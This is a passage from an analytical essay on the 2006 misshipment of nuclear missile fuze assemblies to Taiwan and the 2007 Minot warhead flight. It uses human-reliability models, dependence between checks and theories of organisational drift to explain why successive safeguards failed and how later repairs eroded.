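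The electronic records had similar gaps. When a base issued a part, its stock-keeping software was supposed to create a record that the part was in transit. Donald reports that staff from the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency ran virtual shipments of forward sections and found that a central data exchange rejected these records because of their format. Air Force staff had to correct and resubmit thousands of them by hand. The systems also did not always send the automatic queries meant to follow up on shipments that had not arrived. In the uncensored parts of the report, Donald does not say whether either fault affected the four assemblies in March 2005.

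Stock counts were no more likely to reveal the loss. The New York Sun's *Delivery of Missile Fuses to Taiwan Triggers Alarm* reported that officials never knew the fuzes were gone despite quarterly inventory checks. According to Arms Control Today, one reason is that the fuzes had gone to Hill as excess material, which the contractor did not have to include in its quarterly reconciliations. Donald's initial assessment lists the four as serviceable and ready for issue, but they could still have been excess, since a base can have more working parts than it needs.

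Many counts would have missed the loss anyway because of the wrong label. Staff at F. E. Warren had sent the assemblies away and no longer expected to find them there. At Hill, the four containers marked as batteries would have matched a stock record that listed four batteries. To find the loss, someone had to check a list of every assembly's serial number against the assemblies themselves, and the Air Force had given up its specialised tracking system for these parts several years before.

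Donald said the specific cause of the shipment was this dependence on ordinary supply procedures, together with the failure to follow them. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), Gates said the supply system was built to move large quantities of mostly low-value material, and that mistakes do occur in it. A mislabelled battery would have done the Air Force little harm, but the same system also handled classified missile parts, with no independent record to check for mistakes against.

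### From Utah to Tainan

On 16 June 2006 the depot at Hill received Taiwan's order for four batteries. Taipei Times (2008) reported that they were for the army's UH-1H helicopters. The depot began the shipment on 1 August. It sent four containers that officials thought held batteries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile parts sent to Taiwan in error*. The New York Sun described the containers as cylinders nearly 33 inches high and almost 19 inches across. Neither Spencer and colleagues nor the uncensored parts of Donald's report mention anyone looking inside the containers before they left.

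Three of the containers took 85 days to reach the aviation depot in Tainan, and the fourth took 100.

Donald dates the depot's shipment of the assemblies to 1 August 2006. His date is better than the June date that Spencer and colleagues give, because he worked from the supply records and the Air Force's announcement also gives August. June may be the month in which the order reached the depot. Some press reports put the shipment in the autumn, which is when the containers arrived.

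Spencer and colleagues write that Taiwan requested 135 helicopter batteries in 2005, whereas Donald records a request for four. Both figures could be right if the four were one instalment of a larger purchase, but neither source says so.

### Taiwan's complaint

The US and Taiwan at first disagreed publicly about when Taiwan had reported the problem. *Bush seeks to reassure China on shipment* (Hille, McGregor and Sevastopulo, 2008) reports that the Pentagon initially said Taiwan had informed it only in January 2008. Lisa Chi, a spokeswoman for Taiwan's military, replied that Taiwan had put the shipment in classified storage and told the Americans immediately after receiving it in August 2006. A senior US official accepted Taiwan's version, but later the same day a person familiar with the investigation said Taiwan had first raised concerns in January 2007.

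Donald's findings support the last date. The discrepancy report is dated 19 January 2007, almost three months after the first three containers arrived and ten weeks after the fourth. Chi's August date cannot be right, since nothing reached Taiwan until late October. Taiwan may have contacted the Americans informally before filing the report. Censors removed two timeline entries for the period between the arrivals and June 2007, and one of them could record an earlier contact.

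A third version is harder to believe. Taipei Times, apparently drawing on Taiwan's defence ministry, reported that staff found the error only in March 2008, when they tried to unpack what they thought were batteries. Senior US officers told reporters much the same. But Taiwan had filed a discrepancy report fourteen months earlier, so someone there knew by then that the delivery was wrong. March 2008 may instead be when the two sides learned what the objects were. Taiwanese staff may also have recognised the mistake from the outside of the containers in 2007 and left them closed.

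#### How American officials handled it

The complaint reached the Defense Logistics Agency on paper in January 2007. The next recorded action was 137 days later, on 5 June, when the US Army Security Assistance Command, which was administering the sale, sent a follow-up through the electronic system for discrepancy reports. Donald found that the follow-up broke the rules on timeliness. The agency finished processing the report only after American staff had identified and recovered the assemblies in March 2008.

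Officials discussed the matter with Taiwan in the meantime, but they thought it concerned only batteries. Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, told reporters that his side had assumed the two governments were talking about different sorts of batteries. According to Reuters, he also said there had been an effort to reimburse Taiwan. Arms Control Today reports that Taiwan had said it had not received its batteries, but had not said that it had nuclear fuzes.

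Taiwan may not have been able to say what the parts were. They were classified, and a Taiwanese supply clerk had no reason to recognise the nose of an American warhead's re-entry vehicle. Taiwan had done its part by reporting that the delivery was wrong, and the Americans were better placed to find out what they had sent. A photograph or serial numbers would probably have been enough to identify the parts, but the public accounts mention no request for either before March 2008.

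Instead, the Defense Logistics Agency authorised disposal. Donald criticised the agency for not identifying the material first, and said its handling of the report delayed the recovery and could have allowed the assemblies to be compromised. The Financial Times (2008) quotes a defence official as saying the Pentagon told Taiwan to destroy the shipment. Vice Admiral Wu Wei-rong, the head of Taiwan's armaments bureau, also said the Americans had at one point told Taiwan to dispose of it. None of these sources dates the instruction.

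This was a dangerous way to close a case involving classified missile parts, though it would have been reasonable for unwanted batteries, which might have cost more to return than they were worth. The assemblies could have ended up with a scrap dealer, and the Americans might never have learned what they had lost. Wu told Taiwan's legislature that the Pentagon had first asked Taiwan to handle the matter itself, "but we could not". Taipei Times does not record why. The United States got its parts back partly because Taiwan did not carry out an American instruction.

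#### Recognition and recovery

On Thursday 20 March 2008, Pentagon officials realised that Taiwan had the missile fuzes. The sources differ on who identified them. According to Taiwan's account, reported by Hille and colleagues, American officials identified the contents of the four boxes. According to the Air Force's announcement and the Los Angeles Times, the Taiwanese told the Americans. The two sides had been corresponding for more than a year, so both may have helped identify the objects.

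Gates learned of the error on 21 March and ordered his staff to regain control of the assemblies. *Taiwan Cooperates on Return of ICBM Components* (Minnick, 2008) cites a US source as saying that within hours Taiwan had located the assemblies, let American staff in to take charge of them, and then approved the flight home unusually quickly. The staff came from the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as an embassy because the US and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations.

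For fourteen months, American officials treated the complaint as a routine problem with a cheap item. When they understood that it was not, they acted at once and recovered the assemblies in less than a week, so distance and Taiwanese reluctance do not explain the earlier delay. The Pentagon announced the error on 25 March, the day the assemblies reached Hill. Taiwan still had no batteries, and Wu said his ministry had billed the Pentagon for compensation and placed a new order.

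### A fifth assembly under another battery's number

After the discovery in Taiwan, another Mk-12 assembly turned up under a different battery's stock number. It was one of several sensitive missile components that were not under proper control. Donald found that it had reached the depot at Hill about a year after the first four, by a similar route through receiving, and concluded that the first error was not isolated.

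The fifth assembly would have arrived around spring 2006, before Taiwan's order, and then went unnoticed for about two years. If a customer had ordered that type of battery during that time, the depot could have made the same mistake again.

This case also makes it less likely that staff picked the battery number at random. The two Defense Logistics Agency centres that supplied spare parts for aircraft and for land and sea forces managed about three million items in total. Staff picking at random from that many items would be very unlikely to choose a battery twice. Something about the forward section or its packaging probably led staff to think of a battery both times, and the hazard label is the most obvious candidate. If so, the mistake was likely to recur whenever an assembly arrived without a stock number on the outside and nobody opened the container.

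The Air Force could not use its records to rule out further cases, so in his initial assessment in April 2008 Donald recommended that it reconstruct its inventory of forward sections, including how many it had acquired and used up. On 2 May Gates ordered the Air Force to do this by 25 May, three days after the date of Donald's final report. In June Gates said that the Pentagon's wider inventory of nuclear and nuclear-related materials was complete and that officials were evaluating the results, but he gave no figures.

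## Why did several checks in a row all fail?

Four groups at Minot, from the breakout crew to the aircrew, had a duty to verify the payloads before take-off. An error should very rarely get past four groups if they check independently, but the checks at Minot were not independent. All four groups believed the missiles were inert, some relied on colleagues who had handled the pylon before them, and the schedules in use repeated the same wrong number.

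### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

Suppose that each of two inspectors misses a live warhead 1 time in 100. The chance that both miss it is 1 in 100 multiplied by the chance that the second misses it when the first already has. If the second inspector works independently, the latter chance is also 1 in 100, so both will miss the warhead 1 time in 10,000. If the second inspector trusts the first and approves the load without checking it, both will miss the warhead 1 time in 100, as often as one inspector would alone.

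Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe an operator who must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. In their example, an operator who forgets one valve is sure to forget the other, so if the chance of forgetting one is 1 in 100, the chance of forgetting both is also 1 in 100. Multiplying the two chances as if they were independent would give 1 in 10,000, which underestimates the risk a hundredfold. Swain and Guttmann consider full independence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work.

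Their handbook, written for the US nuclear regulator, sorts dependence into five levels. In the formulas below, N is the probability that a check fails when nothing else has influenced it.

| Dependence on the previous check | Chance of failure after the previous check failed | With N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 |
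| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The 1980 handbook was a draft, but *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the same formulas from the final 1983 edition. One way to read the low-dependence formula is that in 1 case out of 20 the second person repeats the first person's failure, and in the other 19 has the usual chance of failing. The second person repeats the failure in 1 case out of 7 at moderate dependence and 1 out of 2 at high dependence.

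Of four checks in a row, the first fails with probability N, and each of the other three fails with the probability in the table.

| Dependence | Calculation | Chance that all four checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01 × 0.01³ | 1 in 100 million |
| Low | 0.01 × 0.0595³ | about 2 in a million |
| Moderate | 0.01 × 0.151³ | about 3.5 in 100,000 |
| High | 0.01 × 0.505³ | about 1.3 in 1,000 |
| Complete | 0.01 × 1³ | 1 in 100 |

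The value of 0.01 is only an illustration, since nobody measured how often any of these checks failed at Minot. The results assume that a live pylon is already on its way to the aircraft, so they are not the chance of an accident on a given flight.

Even so, the calculation shows how much independence affects the risk. Going from zero to high dependence makes it about 130,000 times more likely that all four checks fail. Four highly dependent checks are also about thirteen times more likely to all fail than two independent ones, which would fail together 1 time in 10,000. Adding a fifth check would cut the remaining risk by a factor of 100 if it were independent, but only by about half at high dependence.

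#### How good are the formulas?

The fractions in the formulas come from judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried spacing the levels evenly, but this made even low dependence look far worse than independence, so they chose smaller steps that gave answers they considered believable. They called the values interim and asked others to test them. According to Yang and Park, analysts have instead used them unchanged for more than forty years.

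Yang and Park made a start on such a test with student operators who ran a start-up on a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated how far failure at one step raised the chance of failure at a later one, on a scale from 0% (independent) to 100% (certain to fail). The results ranged from 20% to 100%, while the handbook uses 5% for low dependence and about 14% for moderate. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 runs, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Every pair had at least one double failure, which probably pushes the estimates up. The students also carried out successive steps themselves rather than checking someone else's work. The experiment gives no reason to think that the handbook exaggerates dependence, but it doesn't show which level fits a weapons crew.

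*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for US nuclear risk analysts, gives another reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 100 million. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so a calculation that produces an error probability that low has probably left out likelier ways for people to fail. The manual suggests a floor of 1 in 100,000 for a single human error. The probability of a combination of errors can go lower, but only if the analyst has a good case that the errors are nearly independent.

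### What tied the checks at Minot together

Checks that rely on the same assumption, label, record or habit tend to fail together, even if the people who carry them out do not influence each other directly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews normally miss a warhead 1 time in 1,000. But on 1 job in 100, everyone is convinced the load is harmless, and each crew misses the warhead 9 times in 10. Averaged over all jobs, each check fails about 1 time in 100, as in the calculation above. Yet all four checks fail together about 1 time in 150, because nearly all the failures happen on the same few jobs. Someone who knew only the average and assumed the checks were independent would expect all four to fail together 1 time in 100 million.

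A ferry flight was that kind of job, since the whole plan assumed the missiles were inert. The care crews took in checking weapons they knew to be live is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat this load.

Whaley and colleagues similarly describe separate tasks as becoming dependent when people carry a mistaken understanding of the situation from one task to the next. This is more likely when they get no sign that they are wrong, or when the situation resembles one they have met many times. Any information strong enough to correct the misunderstanding breaks the dependence. At Minot, that information was on a label inside each missile, where people would see it only if they looked.

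#### Trust in the previous crew

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people involved have similar training and status. Whaley and colleagues add that a second check is likely to depend on the first if the two people know and trust each other and don't use a form. These conditions all seem to fit the single team that did both the breakout and the convoy work at Minot, where one member asked whether the pylon was "good to go" and accepted a colleague's assurance that it was.

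One missed check can also change what the next person sees. In a newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. The pylon's arrival at the aircraft probably looked like evidence that someone had already checked it. The crew chief had even less reason to doubt this because nobody had trained him to check for himself.

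#### One record behind several checks

Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who hands a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm may do its sums perfectly, but it can't find the error because it has no other information. The deputy head of Minot's handling section had much the same problem. He responded to the bay chief's warning by checking another schedule and the whiteboard, but both had the wrong pylon number, so comparing them for longer would not have helped.

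The Taiwan shipment depended even more heavily on its records. Once the containers carried a battery's stock number, repeatedly comparing the label with the stock record or with Taiwan's order would have added nothing to the first comparison.

#### Dependent checks, or just bad ones?

Four checks can also all fail because each one is weak. The navigator's spot check would have missed the warheads half the time even if he had picked a missile at random and worked independently of everyone else. If all four checks were that weak and independent, they would all fail 1 time in 16. The Defense Science Board's interviews give this explanation some support, because other crews were also confused about what the procedures required, and a belief that this particular load was inert can't fully explain their confusion.

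One incident is not enough to separate the two explanations, and both probably played a part. The case for dependence is strongest in the storage area, where one person accepted another's assurance instead of looking. It is weakest for the aircrew, who came from another base and arrived the next morning. They shared the belief about the load, but they had not been in the shelter or read the whiteboard.

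Analysts also disagree about whether to assume dependence by default. Swain and Guttmann treat dependence as normal between small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and expect anyone who claims independence to justify it. Whaley and colleagues think larger tasks are usually independent, so analysts should have to justify claims of dependence. The Minot checks were larger tasks, but they meet Whaley and colleagues' condition for treating tasks as dependent, because the same mistaken belief affected all of them.

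### Do people miss things because they are rare?

Live warheads on pylons that were supposed to be inert must have been extremely rare, and experiments show that people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 1 image in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

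*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* later reported a larger effect, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

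If every checker missed rare targets 30% of the time, as Wolfe's volunteers did, four independent checks would all fail about 1 time in 120. At the 73% miss rate for the rarest items in the game, they would all fail more than a quarter of the time. Rarity also affects everyone who does the same job, so a second checker has the same weakness as the first.

But these results carry over only partly. Some misses in laboratory searches come from answering too fast, and people often catch these mistakes if they can correct their last response. The game's players were amateurs, although professionals probably suffer from the effect too. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe cites studies in which breast cancer screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers, and suggests that rarity might account for about half of those misses. He also doubts that people can overcome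 the effect by reminding themselves that the search is important.

The bigger problem is that the experiments measure how often people look for something and miss it, but most of those responsible at Minot did not look at the payloads on the live pylon. The label was also in a known place and easy to read, unlike a tool hidden in a cluttered bag. The experiments may still help explain why crews lost interest in looking, since people who see years of harmless results learn to expect a check to find nothing. But they are poor evidence that a crew who looked would have missed the warheads.

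### What double-checking achieves in hospitals

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it, so they are one of the few places where researchers have measured the effect of a second check.

Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks in a simulated emergency. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Nurses found the wrong vial in 54% of single checks and 100% of double checks. They found the wrong dose in 9% of single checks and 33% of double checks.

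In this trial the second nurse helped. If two nurses worked independently and each found the dosing error 9% of the time, at least one of them would find it about 17% of the time, and the pairs did at least that well. But this comparison is very rough, because each group had only about twenty pairs. The nurses also knew they were in a simulation, and probably paid more attention than they would on an ordinary shift.

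The results from real wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did some form of double check on more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. Where the rules required a double check, the researchers found no clear link between doing one and making fewer errors.

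Doses that nurses chose to double-check when the rules did not require it had roughly 30% lower odds of an error. Because the study was observational, this might mean that people check better when they have a reason to, or that more careful nurses ask for a second check more often. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether they would have worked better.

The double checks on those wards resemble the one in the shelter at Minot, where one person told a colleague the conclusion before the colleague had looked. In both places, an auditor could have counted two checks in the paperwork when only one person, or possibly nobody, had examined anything.

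### Can extra checks make a system less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that backups, which engineers add so that one failure will not be fatal, can backfire in several ways. He made the case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces, and again in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

- A backup can cause an accident of its own. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.
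- People may take less care when they know that others share the duty, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- Managers may use the extra margin of safety to work faster or take more risks.
- Extra guards can increase the danger from insiders, since any one of them could turn out to be a thief or saboteur.

Social shirking fits Minot best, because some witnesses treated a colleague's check as a substitute for the tow driver's own. There is less evidence for the other mechanisms. No extra check caused the mix-up, and although the crews overlapped their work to save time, the investigators did not establish that they felt free to do so because more checks lay ahead.

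Minot is good evidence that extra checks add less safety than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Sagan makes the stronger claim that extra checks can leave a system less safe than it would be with fewer. In Swain and Guttmann's formulas this can't happen if N stays the same, because even a completely dependent check does no harm. For Sagan's claim to hold, each person must become less reliable when others are also checking.

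A small rise in each inspector's failure rate can cancel the benefit of adding inspectors. Suppose one inspector fails 1% of the time, and a second inspector joins whose check is highly dependent on the first. If sharing the job makes each of them fail about 2% of the time, the pair is no better than the single inspector was. With four highly dependent inspectors, the benefit disappears once each fails about 6.6% of the time. Nobody knows whether the crews at Minot became that careless because others were also checking, so we can't tell from the incident whether fewer checks would have been safer.

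#### The replies from high-reliability theory

Sagan was arguing partly against researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. One of their papers, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, 1987), describes aircraft carriers, where several people follow each landing and constantly tell one another what they see. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations, and must do so if something looks wrong. In the researchers' view, overlapping checks work when people communicate and anyone can act on a doubt.

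La Porte also replied to Sagan in 1994, in *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that the group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, and had only described what some unusually reliable organisations had in common.

If Minot had worked like the well-run flight decks in the carrier research, the bay chief's doubt would probably have stopped the work until someone had looked inside a missile.

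But reliability was harder to achieve in a weapons storage area than on an aircraft carrier. A bad landing is obvious within seconds, and carrier crews handle many landings a day. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, and a skipped check has no visible result if the load happens to be inert. Crews could skip checks for a long time and take the lack of trouble as proof that they were doing their job well. Sagan's pessimism seems better suited to this kind of work, where people rarely find out about their mistakes, though the Berkeley group may still be right about carriers.

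### Why did the check at Barksdale work?

The airmen who found the warheads at Barksdale shared the belief that had misled everyone else, that the missiles were inert, but their check was more independent in other ways. They belonged to a different unit, had taken no part in the work at Minot, and had no colleague beside them who had just vouched for the pylon. Most importantly, they relied on the label inside the missile, which the scheduling error could not affect.

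However, a different unit and a fresh start can't be the whole explanation. The aircrew also came from Barksdale, and the navigator missed the warheads because he inspected the wrong pylon. The Barksdale ground staff who unloaded the missiles didn't notice the warheads either. Distance from Minot's habits may have helped, but people still missed the warheads when they didn't look inside a missile on the pylon carrying them.

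Recipients do not always check what they receive, either. When the four fuze assemblies arrived at the Hill depot in 2005, its staff shelved the containers without opening them.

The Barksdale crew may also have been better at the job. The Board says only that they followed the proper procedure, which could describe a conscientious crew as well as an independent one. If N is 0.01, the formulas give an independent check a 99% chance of finding the warheads and a highly dependent one a 49.5% chance. The discovery is only twice as likely under independence as under high dependence, so it proves little beyond ruling out complete dependence for that one check.

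The better evidence is how each base handled a doubt. Both had someone alert enough to raise a question. At Minot, a colleague relied on another schedule to answer it, while a supervisor at Barksdale looked inside a missile.

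## Why had the safeguards weakened, and did the repairs last?

The safeguards weakened over about fifteen years as the Air Force broke up the organisations that had enforced them and units found quicker ways to work. Nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these changes. After 2008 the Air Force brought back many of the old controls, which probably made another flight like the one from Minot much less likely. But the repairs created new problems, and by 2014 the nuclear force was in trouble again for different reasons.

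### The end of Strategic Air Command

Until 1992, Strategic Air Command ran the nuclear bombers, the land-based missiles and the tankers that refuelled the bombers. It had a manual for every job and drilled its crews to follow checklists exactly. The Air Force disbanded it that June, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to the Defense Science Board, its forces ended up in three commands, none of which focused mainly on nuclear operations. The bombers joined Air Combat Command, which mostly flew fighters, and the missiles eventually went to Air Force Space Command.

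Supervision of the B-52s then weakened further. To save staff, Air Combat Command took over responsibility for the two B-52 wings' operations, training and maintenance from Eighth Air Force, the headquarters directly above them. The Board found that by 2007 no headquarters above the wings concentrated on the bombers' nuclear mission. The most senior officer in Air Combat Command who worked on it every day in 2007 was a colonel, whereas a four-star general had done so in 1990.

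Units were supposed to send proposed changes in procedure to command headquarters for review, but Spencer and colleagues report that few did, because nobody held them accountable for it. This helps explain why local shortcuts could last for years.

The crews' priorities had changed too. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers told the Board they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. For nuclear training, the course for new B-52 crews included one simulator session and no flights. One experienced aircraft commander said, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." Crews had come to see handling warheads as an exercise in which they took some weapons out, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back.

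The Board accepted that there were good reasons for most of these changes. The main enemy had gone, and commanders needed the bombers for conventional wars. It objected to the changes' cumulative effect, which no single headquarters had been able to see.

### How missile parts became ordinary stock

The Air Force once managed the parts that went to Taiwan through a dedicated system. Donald traces that system to 1952, when a depot at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio took charge of nuclear supplies. By the 1990s the depot's Nuclear Weapons Directorate managed 11,796 Air Force items, including the Mk-12 forward section. The directorate had its own item managers and warehouses, including a segregated area for classified parts. Its database recorded the serial number of each forward section, and staff used it to manage receipts and shipments.

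The Air Force took this system apart in three steps.

- In 1995 a federal commission on base closures recommended closing the depot. Most of the work on missile parts moved to the Ogden centre in Utah, and the dedicated warehouses disappeared.
- On 15 July 1999 a memorandum from Air Force Materiel Command, which ran the depots, abolished the special category for nuclear parts. Depots were to manage them like other stock.
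- On 5 October 2001 Space Command told the missile bases to hand over to base supply any such parts that their munitions accountable officers still held. It presented the change as a way to get parts to units more easily.

The Air Force could have kept the special category after the closure by moving the database and the segregated storage to Utah along with the work. Donald concluded that individual commands made these decisions without appreciating the effect on the whole system or properly assessing the risk of abandoning strict controls. He also wrote that the ordinary supply system could have kept the parts safe if everyone had worked flawlessly, so the reorganisation did not cause the shipment by itself.

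The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) found that the San Antonio directorate's functions had gone to six organisations and that very little of its special expertise had survived.

It became unclear who was responsible for the missiles themselves. When Donald's team asked who was in charge of keeping the Minuteman III in working order, the commands disagreed, and their official documents contradicted one another. In 2006 Space Command cut $25 million a year from a $125 million engineering contract for the missile without reviewing in detail what the engineers did or what risk the cut would bring.

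### The warnings

Advisers had been reporting a decline since the mid-1990s. The 2008 Defense Science Board report reprints parts of three earlier reviews.

In 1995 the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety, the forerunner of the Board's task force, warned that the bomber units still had plenty of nuclear experience but would soon lose it unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. A 1998 review reported that people in the Navy and the Air Force no longer saw nuclear work as a promising career, and that the command responsible for the bombers had stopped its nuclear readiness inspections for three years. By 2006, reviewers described senior attention to managing nuclear weapons as "minimal at best". The Board found that the Pentagon had received these reports politely but carried out very few of the recommendations with lasting effect.

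These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. The reviews predicted a general decline but did not mention crews skipping payload checks. The 1995 and 1998 reviews both praised the operational units' competence, so a busy official could have found them fairly reassuring. Many of their recommendations concerned senior posts and offices in Washington, and it is not obvious that a new assistant secretary of defense would have made anyone at Minot check the payloads.

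Two other warnings came much closer to predicting what went wrong. In one, according to Spencer and colleagues, someone at a meeting of Minot's bomb wing in the spring of 2007 raised the possibility of mistaking a nuclear warhead for a non-nuclear one. Staff at the meeting dismissed the idea because they thought there were too many safeguards for that to happen. The story has no named source, but if it is accurate, the staff saw the number of safeguards as a reason not to worry about whether any of them worked.

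The other warning came in November 2005, when an Air Force audit found that depot staff were not opening and inspecting containers as the rules required. The four assemblies were already on a shelf in Utah under a battery's stock number, but Taiwan did not place its order until seven months later. An effective response to the audit could have prevented the shipment, and might have stopped the fifth assembly from going astray the following spring.

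### Two ways for a rule to wear away

In procedural drift, quicker local practices that nobody formally approved gradually replace written procedure. The idea comes largely from Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar who called it practical drift. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he examined an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American army helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The rules barred aircraft from entering the protected zone until fighters had swept it, but the helicopters had long been going in earlier. They were also using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, and nobody had corrected the mistake.

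Snook explains the drift in stages. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which many units depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly affect each other, so the rules seem needlessly strict and people adapt them to get the work done. Nothing bad happens, and newcomers learn the adapted version as the normal way to do the job. Then one day the units do depend on one another, and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

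This fits Minot well, where skipped payload checks did no harm until 29 August 2007, when everyone further down the line needed one.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, a problem the designers had not expected. Each time a shuttle came back safely, engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and their conclusion passed the programme's formal reviews. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that managers had largely followed the safety rules while their idea of acceptable damage kept expanding, contrary to the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

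The Air Force's safeguards weakened in both ways. Crews at Minot overlapped their work without their superiors' approval, as in Snook's account. The 1999 memorandum and the end of signed handovers for bomber weapons are closer to Vaughan's, because people with authority changed the standard itself. An inspector who compares practice with the rulebook can catch an unapproved shortcut, but will find nothing wrong with a crew that correctly follows a weakened rule.

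Both books work backwards from a disaster, which is a weakness. Shortcuts are common even in workplaces that never have a disaster, so finding them after an accident does not prove that they caused it. At Minot the link is unusually direct, because a proper check of pylon G2203 would have revealed the warheads.

### Which explanation fits best?

The Air Force at first blamed individuals. Lieutenant General Darnell told the Senate in February 2008 that the root causes were failures of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen in the units at Minot and Barksdale. Negligence clearly played a part. People skipped checks they had a duty to make, and the Air Force's reorganisation didn't stop the Barksdale crew from finding the warheads. But a few careless airmen can't explain the poor control of parts that Donald found at all three missile bases and the Utah depot, among people who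 had nothing to do with the flight.

Lost expertise explains the Taiwan shipment better than the Minot flight. Only half of the 22 commanders and deputy commanders in the units Donald examined had a background in missiles, and warehouse staff lacked the training to understand their catalogue. At Minot, crews skipped a check that took very little expertise, reading a label through a window. Experienced supervisors might have noticed the skipped checks earlier, so lost expertise may still have contributed indirectly.

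Spencer and colleagues' most prominent finding is poor leadership, which could explain almost any failure. A more useful approach is to compare the Air Force with the Navy, which also went through the end of the Cold War. The Navy kept its nuclear weapons under a single technical organisation, Strategic Systems Programs, which the Defense Science Board found virtually unchanged. This suggests that the Air Force's decline was not inevitable.

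The comparison has limits. The Navy also runs nuclear reactors, which gave it a reason to maintain strict discipline whatever happened to its weapons. It also had lapses, and in 2003 it fired commanders at its submarine missile base at Bangor, Washington, after someone left a ladder in a missile tube. Nobody inspected the two services in the same way, either. Donald, himself an admiral, gathered only background information from the Navy and drew no conclusions about it.

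The evidence that reorganisation without a proper risk assessment weakened the safeguards is strongest for Taiwan, where documents show the Air Force giving up one control after another. The evidence for Minot is more circumstantial. The flight took place fifteen years after Strategic Air Command ended, and Sagan's history of accidents and false alarms shows that the old command was far from faultless.

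The explanations are most convincing when combined. Individuals made the immediate errors, as people in any large organisation will, but reorganisation and inattention had removed many of the people and records that might have helped catch those errors in time or shown that they were becoming routine.

### Punishments and new rules

After the Minot flight the Air Force disciplined people from the enlisted ranks up to colonel, but no generals. In June 2008, after receiving Donald's report on the Taiwan shipment, Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head, Secretary Michael Wynne, and its top officer, General Michael Moseley. In September the Air Force disciplined fifteen officers over the shipment, six of them generals. Spencer and colleagues note that two reprimanded generals stayed in essential nuclear posts because the service needed their knowledge and experience, which suggests it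 had few experts left.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Air Force to bring back signed handovers, with serial numbers, whenever a nuclear-capable cruise missile left the storage area. It also wanted live warheads stored separately from inert payloads. Both changes were good remedies for the Minot error.

The Air Force revised its nuclear maintenance instruction on 17 January 2008. The new version required each base's munitions accountable officer to have at least twelve months' experience managing nuclear weapons maintenance. During a transfer, crews in the field had to fax signed copies of the custody form to that officer, so that someone away from the site would have a record.

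### What Donald found a few months later

Donald's team visited the bases that spring and found that some of the new rules were already slipping.

At Malmstrom the accountable officer lacked the required twelve months' experience, and nobody had applied for a waiver. The officer at Minot's bomb wing also lacked the experience but had a waiver. Most of the fax machines in the field at Malmstrom were broken, so instead of faxing signed custody forms, crews emailed forms on which someone had typed the responsible person's name.

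This was procedural drift within about four months of a new rule, in a service that had just had its worst nuclear custody failure in decades. The people involved were probably trying to be helpful. They could not send a fax, so they sent the same information another way. But a signature is at least some evidence that the named person was there and accepted the weapon. Anyone can type a name, so the typed form showed only that somebody had filled it in, and the paperwork lost most of its value as evidence.

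The lessons of Minot had not spread widely, either. Two Utah organisations that managed and repaired Minuteman parts told the team that they had never received a report on the flight, so they had done nothing in response. When they read the investigation during Donald's visit, both found actions in it that were useful to them. Twentieth Air Force, which ran the missile wings, had paused work for training and told its units the basic facts, but it had not asked them to check themselves for similar weaknesses.

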